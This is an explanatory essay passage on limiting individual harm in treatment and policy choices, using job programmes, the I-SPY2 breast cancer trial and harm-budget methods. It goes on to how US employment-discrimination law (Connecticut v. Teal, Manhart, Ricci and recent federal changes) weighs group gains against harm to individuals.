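| No experience, no licence | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| No experience, licence | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Recent experience | 50% | 90% | 80% |

The rule that looked safe harms at least 2.5% of the whole group, because the success rate of people with neither experience nor a licence falls from 20% to 10%. The rule was already harming these people before the office recorded licences, but the combined success rate didn't show it because people with licences gained.

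Even without finer data, an assumption about how people's two outcomes are related can show that such a rule does harm. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, limit the correlation between a person's outcomes with and without treatment. They show that the lower end can then be above zero even if the treatment helps on average. For a type with a given correlation r, the harm rate is

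p0(1 − p1) − r × √(p0(1 − p0)p1(1 − p1)).

For the inexperienced half, whose success rate rises from 10% to 30%, a correlation of zero gives a harm rate of 7%. If the correlation is at most 0.3, at least 2.9% of them must lose. The correlation could be as high as 0.51, and then nobody would lose. The trial cannot show which value is right, so any conclusion about harm depends on the correlation assumed.

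Kallus also asks what share of people would get the wrong programme under a rule that always chooses the better one for their type. These include people who miss out on a job because the rule keeps them on the default. For the French programmes, compared two at a time, the share could be as low as zero or as high as roughly 20% to 24%.

### From the population to the individual

In the example, an office applies the no-harm constraint to smaller and smaller groups. In each row of the table, the office uses the policy with the highest average success among those that do not lower the success rate of any group it can distinguish.

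| What the office records | Who switches | Overall success | Harm rate the office can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everyone | 55% | 0 to 45% |
| Experience | People without experience | 60% | 0 to 5% |
| Experience and licence | People without experience who have a licence | 62.5% | 0% |

The three types show that if the office records nothing, the switch harms at least 7.5% of people, but the office can't detect this harm. Recording experience protects the experienced half. If the office records licences too, it also protects people with neither experience nor a licence. Average success rises with each addition.

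The last row reaches zero only because nobody in the remaining type finds work under the default. If 5% of that type did, the office could no longer rule out that the switch harms that entire 5%. It could look for another trait that separates them from the rest, but dividing people by several traits at once soon produces groups too small to test, as with the kidney patients.

Even with unlimited participants, the trial would show each person's outcome under only one programme, so it could not identify the people who lose by a change. The weak evidence that Christy and Kowalski describe does not identify them either. A government that wants to protect these people can still choose a policy whose highest possible harm rate is low, but this may mean withholding a programme that helps most of the people it affects.

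## A breast cancer trial and the price of limiting individual harm

In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) derive a rule for choosing which people to switch to a new treatment while limiting individual harm, and apply it to a breast cancer trial. The rule leaves some patients on a treatment that is worse on average. Sarvet and Stensrud object that when the outcome is survival, such rules generally lead to more deaths.

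### A budget for harm

The method starts from a baseline policy, which is the treatment each patient gets now. For each combination of recorded characteristics and current treatment, the planner chooses what share of patients to move and to which treatment. The planner seeks the best average outcome while keeping the harm rate within a limit, called the harm budget, even in the worst case consistent with the data. Harm is measured against each patient's current treatment.

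Suppose outcomes are either good or bad. Write p for the success rate on the current treatment and q for the success rate on the best treatment for that kind of patient. As with the job seekers, the share who lose by the switch can be at most p or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. The priority score is

(q − p) / min(p, 1 − q),

which is the average gain per unit of worst-case harm. The planner switches the patients with the highest score first and works down the list until the worst-case harm reaches the budget.

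Everyone who switches goes straight to the best treatment for their kind of patient. Scauda and colleagues call this leapfrogging, and prove that it is always optimal when outcomes are either good or bad and the planner assumes nothing about how a patient's outcomes under different treatments are related. It can fail when outcomes have more than two possible values. In one of their examples, 30% of patients score 2 on the current treatment and the rest score 0. A second treatment gives everyone a 1, and a third gives 60% a 2 and the rest a 0. Moving everyone to the second treatment raises the average from 0.6 to 1, with a worst-case expected loss of 0.3 points per patient. Leapfrogging reaches the same average by moving two thirds of patients to the third treatment, but its worst-case expected loss is 0.4.

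### Two groups and three treatments

A small example from the paper has two groups of patients and three treatments, here called A, B and C. Suppose 100 patients from each group are on each treatment, 600 in total. B is best for the first group and C for the second, so 400 patients could gain on average by switching. Each row of the table covers 100 of these 400.

| Group | Switch | Successes | Average gain | Most who could lose | Priority score | Rank by gain | Rank by score |
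|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A to B | 15 → 65 | 50 | 15 | 3.3 | 1 | 3 |
| First | C to B | 20 → 65 | 45 | 20 | 2.3 | 2 | 4 |
| Second | A to C | 55 → 95 | 40 | 5 | 8.0 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | B to C | 65 → 95 | 30 | 5 | 6.0 | 4 | 2 |

The two rankings put the groups in opposite order. The first group gains more on average, but C fails in only 5% of patients in the second group, so at most 5% of them can be harmed by switching to it.

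Suppose the hospital accepts at most 10 losses among the 600 patients. If it uses the priority score, it can switch all 200 patients in the second group who are not yet on C, which produces 70 more successes. If it uses average gain, it starts with the first group's patients on A and must stop after 67, which produces only 33 more successes.

The order also depends on what the planner assumes about how each patient's outcomes under different treatments are related. The score above requires no such assumption. The planner could instead assume that the outcomes are not negatively correlated, meaning that patients who do well on one treatment are at least as likely as others to do well on another. The success rates cannot confirm this, but under this assumption the worst-case harm falls to p(1 − q). The first group's patients on A then move up from third place to second, and the same budget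 allows about 108 more successes instead of 70.

### What a group guarantee would permit

A group-level no-harm constraint, with the current treatments as the default, permits all four switches because each one raises a group's average outcome. Switching all 400 patients would produce 165 more successes, but up to 45 patients would do worse than on their current treatment, 35 of them in the first group.

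A harm budget of 10 protects those 35, because nobody in the first group switches. But the first group, which was already worse off, then stays at a 33% success rate, while the second group's rises from 72% to 95%. The budget limits only the harm from switching, so it doesn't account for the benefit patients miss by not switching. Scauda and colleagues compare their strict order of priority with the philosopher John Rawls's principle of putting the worst-off first. They acknowledge that their method protects people whom a change would make worse off, who may not be the worst-off to begin with.

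The group constraint also permits changes that the budget rules out. Suppose the hospital has only 100 doses of B for the first group. It could give them to the patients now on A and move those now on B to C. There would be 50 more successes among the patients moved to B and 45 fewer among those moved to C, so the group's average would rise slightly and the constraint would allow the change. But at least 45 patients who were doing well on B would do badly on C.

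However, the budget applies to the population as a whole, and Scauda and colleagues warn that it does not protect every subgroup. Suppose that 10 of the second group's 100 patients on A are over 80, and that the planner has no record of age. Switching to C lowers successes among these 10 from 9 to 6 and raises them among the other 90 from 46 to 89. The totals are still 55 and 95, so this switch still comes first on the list, although the oldest patients do worse on average. A no-harm constraint that lists patients over 80 as a group would forbid it.

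This difference disappears once the hospital records patients' ages. The method would then leave the oldest patients on A, because it moves people only to the treatment with the highest success rate among patients with the same recorded characteristics. Its policy therefore satisfies the no-harm constraint for every group that those characteristics define.

### The I-SPY2 trial

I-SPY2 is a trial of drugs that patients take before breast cancer surgery. Scauda and colleagues use data on 987 patients and ten treatments, including a control. Success is a pathologic complete response, meaning no invasive cancer remains in the tissue removed during surgery. They divide patients into four subtypes, according to whether the tumour has hormone receptors (HR) and whether it has high levels of the protein HER2; triple-negative tumours have neither.

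Excluding the best treatment for each subtype leaves 24 subtype-treatment pairs from which patients could switch. Applying the formulas to the trial's raw response rates gives these ranks for five of the pairs.

| Subtype | Switch | Success rate | Most who could lose | Rank by gain | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-negative | Control to pembrolizumab | 19% → 66% | 19% | 1 | 1 |
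| HR-negative, HER2-positive | Control to pertuzumab | 42% → 80% | 20% | 2 | 3 |
| HR-positive, HER2-positive | Control to T-DM1 with pertuzumab | 16% → 51% | 16% | 3 | 2 |
| Triple-negative | Ganitumab to pembrolizumab | 33% → 66% | 33% | 4 | 9 |
| HR-positive, HER2-negative | Ganetespib to pembrolizumab | 13% → 30% | 13% | 14 | 5 |

The last two rows swap places. Triple-negative patients on ganitumab would gain 32 percentage points on average by switching, but a third of them respond to ganitumab, and in the worst case all of those patients would lose their response. HR-positive, HER2-negative patients on ganetespib would gain only about 18 points, but few of them respond to ganetespib, so few could lose a response by switching.

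To allow for chance, Scauda and colleagues sort the pairs into tiers. One pair ranks above another only if there is more than a 70% probability that its score is higher. Moving triple-negative patients off the control treatment is the top priority by average gain. The cautious priority score puts three pairs in the top tier, all involving the control treatment. The paper names the HR-negative, HER2-positive subtype twice, but judging by the response rates, the third pair appears to be the HR-positive, HER2-positive one. The researchers suggest that regulators could use the top two tiers to help decide which treatments to discontinue for which subtypes.

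The data are too limited for firm conclusions. In simulations with as many patients as the real trial, the method found only about half of the true top three or top six pairs. The pair ranked fourth by the priority score, the drug AMG 386 for HR-negative, HER2-positive patients, has just four patients. I-SPY2 also assigned treatments partly based on finer tumour markers and earlier results, so patients on different drugs may not be comparable. The analysis also leaves out side effects, a common reason for concern about harm from cancer drugs. Scauda and colleagues present it as an illustration and say it should not be used as clinical advice.

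### Other methods that limit harm

Several related methods also assume nothing about how a person's outcomes are related. In *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) look for the policy with the best average result among those for which an upper bound on the share of people harmed is below a limit. In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) give losses more weight than gains and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

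Jin and Egami's method, conformal policy learning, tests for each person the hypothesis that treatment would harm them, and recommends treatment only if the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough. With data from a randomised trial of any size, it keeps the probability that a new person is both treated and harmed at or below a chosen level, such as 5%. This probability is calculated over everyone, including people who go untreated, so if only 10% of people are treated, half of them could be harmed without breaking the limit.

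Other methods make assumptions to get a narrower range or a single number. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (Wu, Jiang and Luo, 2025) also limits the harm rate, but only for a choice between two options where the baseline is to treat nobody. It describes the relationship between a person's two outcomes with a correlation, which cannot be determined from the data.

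In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) consider a series of decisions about the same person and subtract a penalty for the harm rate at each step. They assume a particular form for the relationship between a person's outcomes. The analyst sets the correlation in advance, and they recommend trying a range of values. In their example, four patients each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the eight decisions harm the patient. Replacing the second surgery with medication lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

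### More deaths

Sarvet and Stensrud's objection follows from how these methods work. A planner who can choose any policy picks the one with the fewest deaths. A limit on harm can only rule out policies, so deaths stay the same or increase.

In the drug example, if 100 men go without the drug, 79 die instead of 51, because the 49 it would have saved outnumber the 21 it would have killed. A less strict limit, allowing the drug to cause 10 deaths per 100 men, would let a doctor treat about 48 of them, perhaps chosen by lot, and about 66 of the 100 would die.

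Scauda and colleagues use the same example to argue for their approach. They say that if the drug is scarce, women should get it before men because it kills no women. But their score can produce that order only if the planner also has the survey of what patients chose. With the trial results alone, the worst-case harm is 21% and the score is about 1.3 for both sexes.

Supporters of a limit can reply that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. On that view, withholding the drug from the men is right only if causing a death counts more than 49/21 (about 2.3) times as much as preventing one.

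Any harm budget implies a weight of this kind. Under worst-case harm, the number of people who gain for each person who loses is the priority score plus one. In the example with three treatments, a budget of 10 allows the switch with a score of 6 and rules out the one with a score of 3.3. The hospital is therefore acting as if harming one patient matters as much as helping between 4.3 and 7 patients. If it would not defend a weight that high, it should set a larger budget.

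Some cases do seem to justify a high weight. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, consider a hospital that could kidnap a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. Few people would accept trading one life for five in this way. But the passer-by bears all of the risk and gets none of the benefit, whereas a man offered the drug is more likely to be saved than killed by it, and as far as anyone knows beforehand, every other man faces the same odds. The passer-by's case is therefore a poor reason for withholding the drug from men.

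Sarvet and Stensrud answer the reply by pointing out that nobody can directly check whether a limit on harm has worked. They argue that a government that adopts such a policy forces people to go along with claims no one can verify.

This answer is strongest when the planner has already used all the recorded data. Keeping the current treatment for every group that would lose on average from a change removes all the harm that can be proved from a trial, as with the job seekers. It also improves the overall result, so it doesn't require giving harm extra weight.

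There may be no harm left after this step. In the example with three treatments, the budget of 10 gives up 95 successes in the first group, net of any losses, to prevent between 0 and 35 losses. A hospital could still defend the limit by citing a special duty not to make its current patients worse off. It would then have to explain to the first group why this duty outweighs raising their success rate from 33% to 65%.

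### A penalty for harming one group

Beckers and colleagues combine a count of individual harms with protection for groups. They add up the harm to each person, measured by how far the decision causes that person's well-being to fall below a default level. But they argue that the total is not enough. If a policy harms 1,000 people out of 100,000, it also matters whether those 1,000 are selected by chance or all belong to one identifiable population, such as poor African-Americans.

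Their rule therefore adds a penalty. The planner lists the groups to protect in advance, and the score of a policy is

total harm = sum of individual harms + α, if any listed group's average harm exceeds the population's average by more than β.

The planner chooses α and β. If α is large enough, any policy that avoids the penalty ranks above any policy that incurs it. A group can be as small as one person, so the rule could also protect the passer-by.

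Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. They instead compare each treatment with all the alternatives, so leaving a patient on an inferior treatment can count as harm, which it cannot under the harm budget. In an example from Richens and colleagues, 20% of patients die on each of two treatments. The first treatment harms no one when compared only with no treatment. When it is also compared with the second, it harms 16% of patients, because four fifths of those who die on it would have survived on the second.

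The penalty would help the patients over 80 in the earlier example if they are on the list. Three or four of these 10 patients would lose by switching to C, compared with at most 5 of all 100 patients who make that switch. A harm budget without data on age counts those losses like any others. The penalty would give the hospital a reason to look for a policy that spares the oldest patients.

However, the penalty depends only on harm, not on how much a group gains. If all 400 patients in the example switched, up to 12% of the first group could be harmed, compared with 7.5% of all patients. With β set at 4 percentage points, the worst case would incur the penalty, even though the first group gains 95 successes and the second only 70. The rule also imposes no penalty when a policy makes every group worse off by the same amount, because no group bears a disproportionate share of the harm, although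 the no-harm constraint would forbid such a policy.

Comparing a group's harm with the population's average can reward levelling down. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and one policy harms 10 people in the first group and none in the second. The first group's average harm is 10% and the population's is 5%, so with β at 4 points the penalty applies. Another policy harms the same 10 people and 4 in the second group. This raises the population's average to 7% and reduces the difference to 3 points, so the penalty no longer applies. If α is greater than 4, the second policy ranks higher under the rule, although it harms four more people and helps nobody. Comparing each group's harm with a fixed limit would avoid this problem.

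## Connecticut v. Teal: a group that did well and the people a test shut out

American law limits how employers can weigh a group's gains against harm to its members. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1971, courts have also applied it to disparate impact, which occurs when a requirement that is the same for everyone shuts out a larger share of one group, whatever the employer intended. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Connecticut argued that it had made up for such a requirement by promoting enough Black candidates in the end. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence by five votes to four.

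### A test followed by a choice

In December 1978, a Connecticut welfare agency gave a written test to 329 candidates for permanent jobs as supervisors. Anyone who failed was no longer considered. The state later chose 46 of those who passed, based on their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority.

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
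| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
| Promoted | 11 | 35 |
| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | 42% | 17% |
| Promoted, as a share of all who took the test | 22.9% | 13.5% |

A group's promotion rate is its pass rate multiplied by the share of its passing candidates whom the state promoted. The state promoted a large enough share of the Black candidates who passed to more than offset their lower pass rate.

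Because Black candidates scored 6.7 points lower on average than white candidates, the state had set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the gap in pass rates. The Black pass rate was still only 68% of the white rate. Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of disparate impact. The ratio would have exceeded 80% if five more Black candidates had passed.

Winnie Teal and three other Black employees who failed the test sued in 1979. Each had done the job provisionally for almost two years. The state made the promotions more than a year after they sued and about a month before the trial. The state disputed an appeals court's conclusion that it had used an affirmative-action programme to ensure a significant number of minority supervisors. At trial, the state argued that its "bottom line", the final promotion rates, was a complete defence to the claim.

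### What the majority and the dissent said

The majority relied on the wording of Title VII, which forbids employers to classify employees in ways that deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities because of race. The majority held that the opportunity at stake was the chance to compete for promotion, and that the test had denied the four plaintiffs that chance. Favouring other Black candidates could not justify this. The state could still win by showing that the test measured skills a supervisor needs. Good final results could also help an employer show that it had not meant to discriminate, but the plaintiffs did not have to prove intent.

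Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that Title VII aims to protect individuals, but he distinguished two ways of proving a violation. An employee can show that the employer deliberately treated them worse because of race, or that a neutral practice had a disparate impact on their group. The second kind of claim depends on group results, so nobody could have brought one if only one Black candidate had taken the test. Powell argued that plaintiffs who rely on group figures from the first stage cannot stop the employer from answering with group figures from the final stage.

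Powell also warned that employers would find ways around the ruling. They might drop tests, adopt quotas, or combine the test score with other factors in a single decision. A single decision would leave candidates no separate barrier to challenge, so only the final results would count. With 46 promotions in all, Connecticut could then have met the 80% guideline by promoting 6 Black candidates instead of 11.

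Powell is right that a disparate-impact claim needs group figures, but the final figures do not necessarily settle it. The pass rates show that the test shuts out a larger share of one group, so the employer has to justify the test. Promoting more of that group's members who passed does not show that the test was good at identifying supervisors. Powell's warning about single decisions is harder to answer. *The Bottom Line Limitation to the Rule of Griggs v. Duke Power*, a law review article, argues that courts should reject the bottom-line defence even where most observers assume it still applies.

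### Who lost, and compared with what

Suppose the default is that the state gives the same test and then promotes the same share of the Black and white candidates who pass. About 5 Black candidates would then have been promoted, so the state's actual choices helped the group. Those choices also harmed none of the people who failed, who would not have been promoted either way.

But the plaintiffs objected to the test itself, so a default without the test fits their complaint better. If the state had considered everyone and promoted Black and white candidates at the same rate, about 7 of the 48 Black candidates would have become supervisors. In fact 11 did, so the outcome still satisfies a group-level no-harm constraint. However, each of the 22 who failed the test went from roughly a 15% chance of promotion to none. About three of them would have been promoted under this default, though we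 can't know which ones.

The majority looked at a different outcome, the chance to be considered for promotion. All 48 would have had that chance without the test, but only 26 passed and kept it. The state can identify the 22 who lost it because it knows who failed. They gained nothing when the state promoted 11 other people, and an employer that wanted to compensate them would have to let them compete.

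The test also shut out 53 white candidates, who had no disparate-impact claim because white candidates passed more often. Four white employees joined the lawsuit, but they relied on a state law that requires promotion tests to be job-related. The ruling therefore does not guarantee that each person will do at least as well as under a default. It protects people from an unnecessary barrier only if the barrier falls more heavily on their group, and it lets employers use job-related tests that leave many people worse off.

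Disparate impact also differs from a no-harm constraint because it compares groups with each other. Suppose an old test passes 40% of Black candidates and 50% of white candidates, and a new one passes 45% and 70%. Both groups' pass rates rise, so the new test satisfies a no-harm constraint, but the ratio between the rates falls from 80% to 64%. If the new test passed 30% of each group, the ratio would be 100%, but both groups would be worse off.

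### Higher pension contributions for women

The majority in *Teal* drew on *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a case about pensions. The Department paid retired men and women the same monthly pension if they had the same age, salary and length of service. Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more, and the Department made them contribute 14.84% more than men. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the higher contributions violated Title VII.

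Everyone accepted that women live longer than men on average, but many women die earlier than the average man. A man and a woman who held the same job, retired on the same day and died on the same day would receive the same number of payments, although she had paid more for them. The Court held that even a true generalisation about a group does not justify treating people differently if it does not apply to them. It also noted that part of the difference in life expectancy may be due to men smoking more, which does not affect how long a particular non-smoker will live.

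The Department replied that nobody could know in advance which women would die early, and that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The Court accepted that they would, but pointed out that group insurance works this way. Healthy employees subsidise the medical care of sick ones, and single employees subsidise the pensions of married ones.

A group-level no-harm constraint could have blocked the change that the law required. Suppose all employees earn the same, and each man pays $100 a month while each woman pays $114.84. With 10,000 men and 2,000 women, charging everyone $102.47 would raise the same total. Each woman would save $12.37 and each man would pay $2.47 more, so men as a group would be worse off if the old plan is the default. The Department could avoid this by charging everyone $100 and paying the remaining $29,680 a month itself.

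The ruling was narrow in some respects. An employer may still set aside equal sums for everyone and let retirees buy whatever pension they can get on the open market. The Court also refused to order refunds of past contributions, because refunds could have ruined pension funds and harmed employees who had done nothing wrong.

### When a group guarantee is itself discrimination

The test in *Manhart* is whether an employer would have treated a person differently if only their sex had been different. A designer who built separate hiring models for men and women, as researchers did for diagnosing sleep apnea, would probably fail this test, because a man and a woman with identical records could get different scores. It would be no defence that each model was more accurate for its group than a pooled model. Title VII covers only employment, so this does not settle what a hospital may do in diagnosis.

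An employer can also break the law by reacting to a gap between groups. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. If using the results is the default, throwing them out harmed the firefighters who would have been promoted.

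Together, *Teal* and *Ricci* leave an employer few options once it has the test results. It may have to defend a test that shuts out Black candidates at a higher rate, but it cannot lawfully discard the scores for that reason alone. It can lower both risks by checking, before anyone takes the test, that it measures what the job requires.

The same reasoning applies to software that screens job applicants. If a model rejects some people before a recruiter looks at the rest, it is a barrier like Connecticut's test, and hiring enough members of the group later would not excuse it. If the model's score is only one factor in a single decision, Powell's argument suggests that the final results are what count.

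The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view of fixing such gaps. It considers even a race-neutral change intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because the change harms members of the group that is "balanced down". Choosing the model with the smallest gap between races could count as such a change, even if race is not an input. The opinion does not discuss Pareto improvements, and it is less clear that they would count. But a fixed number of jobs, like a fixed number of loans, leaves little room for them.

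### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directs all federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, including those under Title VII, and orders reviews of pending cases, existing court settlements and state laws.

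The order says that people should be treated as individuals and not as "components of a particular race or group". The Supreme Court used almost the same words in *Manhart*, and in *Teal* it relied on *Manhart* to protect people whom a neutral test had shut out. The *Teal* majority and the administration both claim to defend the individual, but the majority saw the wrong as an unnecessary barrier that fell more heavily on one race, while the administration sees it as a decision influenced by race. The administration says the fear of disparate-impact lawsuits encourages such decisions.

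Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity". If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Constitution requires a narrow reading of each step:

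- The plaintiff must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not some outside factor or another of the employer's practices.
- The employer needs to show only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, knowledge tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related.
- The plaintiff must prove that the alternative works just as well, and loses if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

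On this reading, disparate impact is only a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, but the *Teal* plaintiffs did not have to prove intent. Connecticut's written test would be presumed lawful, and any racial preference in the second stage would be the more likely violation. The opinion does not mention *Teal*.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has been withdrawing its guidance. On June 29, 2026, it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, and DirectEmployers (2026) warns that employers can no longer cite them as a good-faith defence for actions taken after that date. Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the agency voted in October to drop its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal records.

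The EEOC also plans to rescind its selection guidelines, which contain the 80% guideline. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the plan to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC has said that rescission would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines, but some have already dropped them. The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed them from its hiring rules, and Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* reports that the Labor Department rescinded its version for federal contractors, effective October 26, 2026.

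Agencies have made similar changes outside employment. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Education Department did the same to its rules for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

None of this repeals the 1991 law. The June opinion is not a court ruling, and Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that it binds only the EEOC. Workers can still sue for disparate impact themselves under Title VII or state law, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out.

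The Supreme Court could still limit those lawsuits. In *Ricci*, it left open whether fear of disparate-impact liability can ever justify race-based decisions under the Constitution. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the Court held in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) that the Voting Rights Act's provision on discriminatory results applies only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office wants courts to read Title VII the same way. But *Callais* was a voting case and did not overrule *Teal*.

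Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that disparate impact is one of the few existing legal tools for holding employers accountable when automated systems reject qualified people. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, says the legal test for software, as for any other screening device, is whether it measures what the job requires.

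Applicants who sue on their own will need data to show a disparate impact. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop collecting employers' reports on workforce demographics. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the number of workers of each sex and race in ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Losing these reports would make it harder to compare companies' final results. But they show only who works at a company, so they could not have revealed the 22 Black candidates who failed Connecticut's test. Detecting that kind of exclusion requires pass rates for each group at each stage of selection, which an applicant would usually have to get from the employer.
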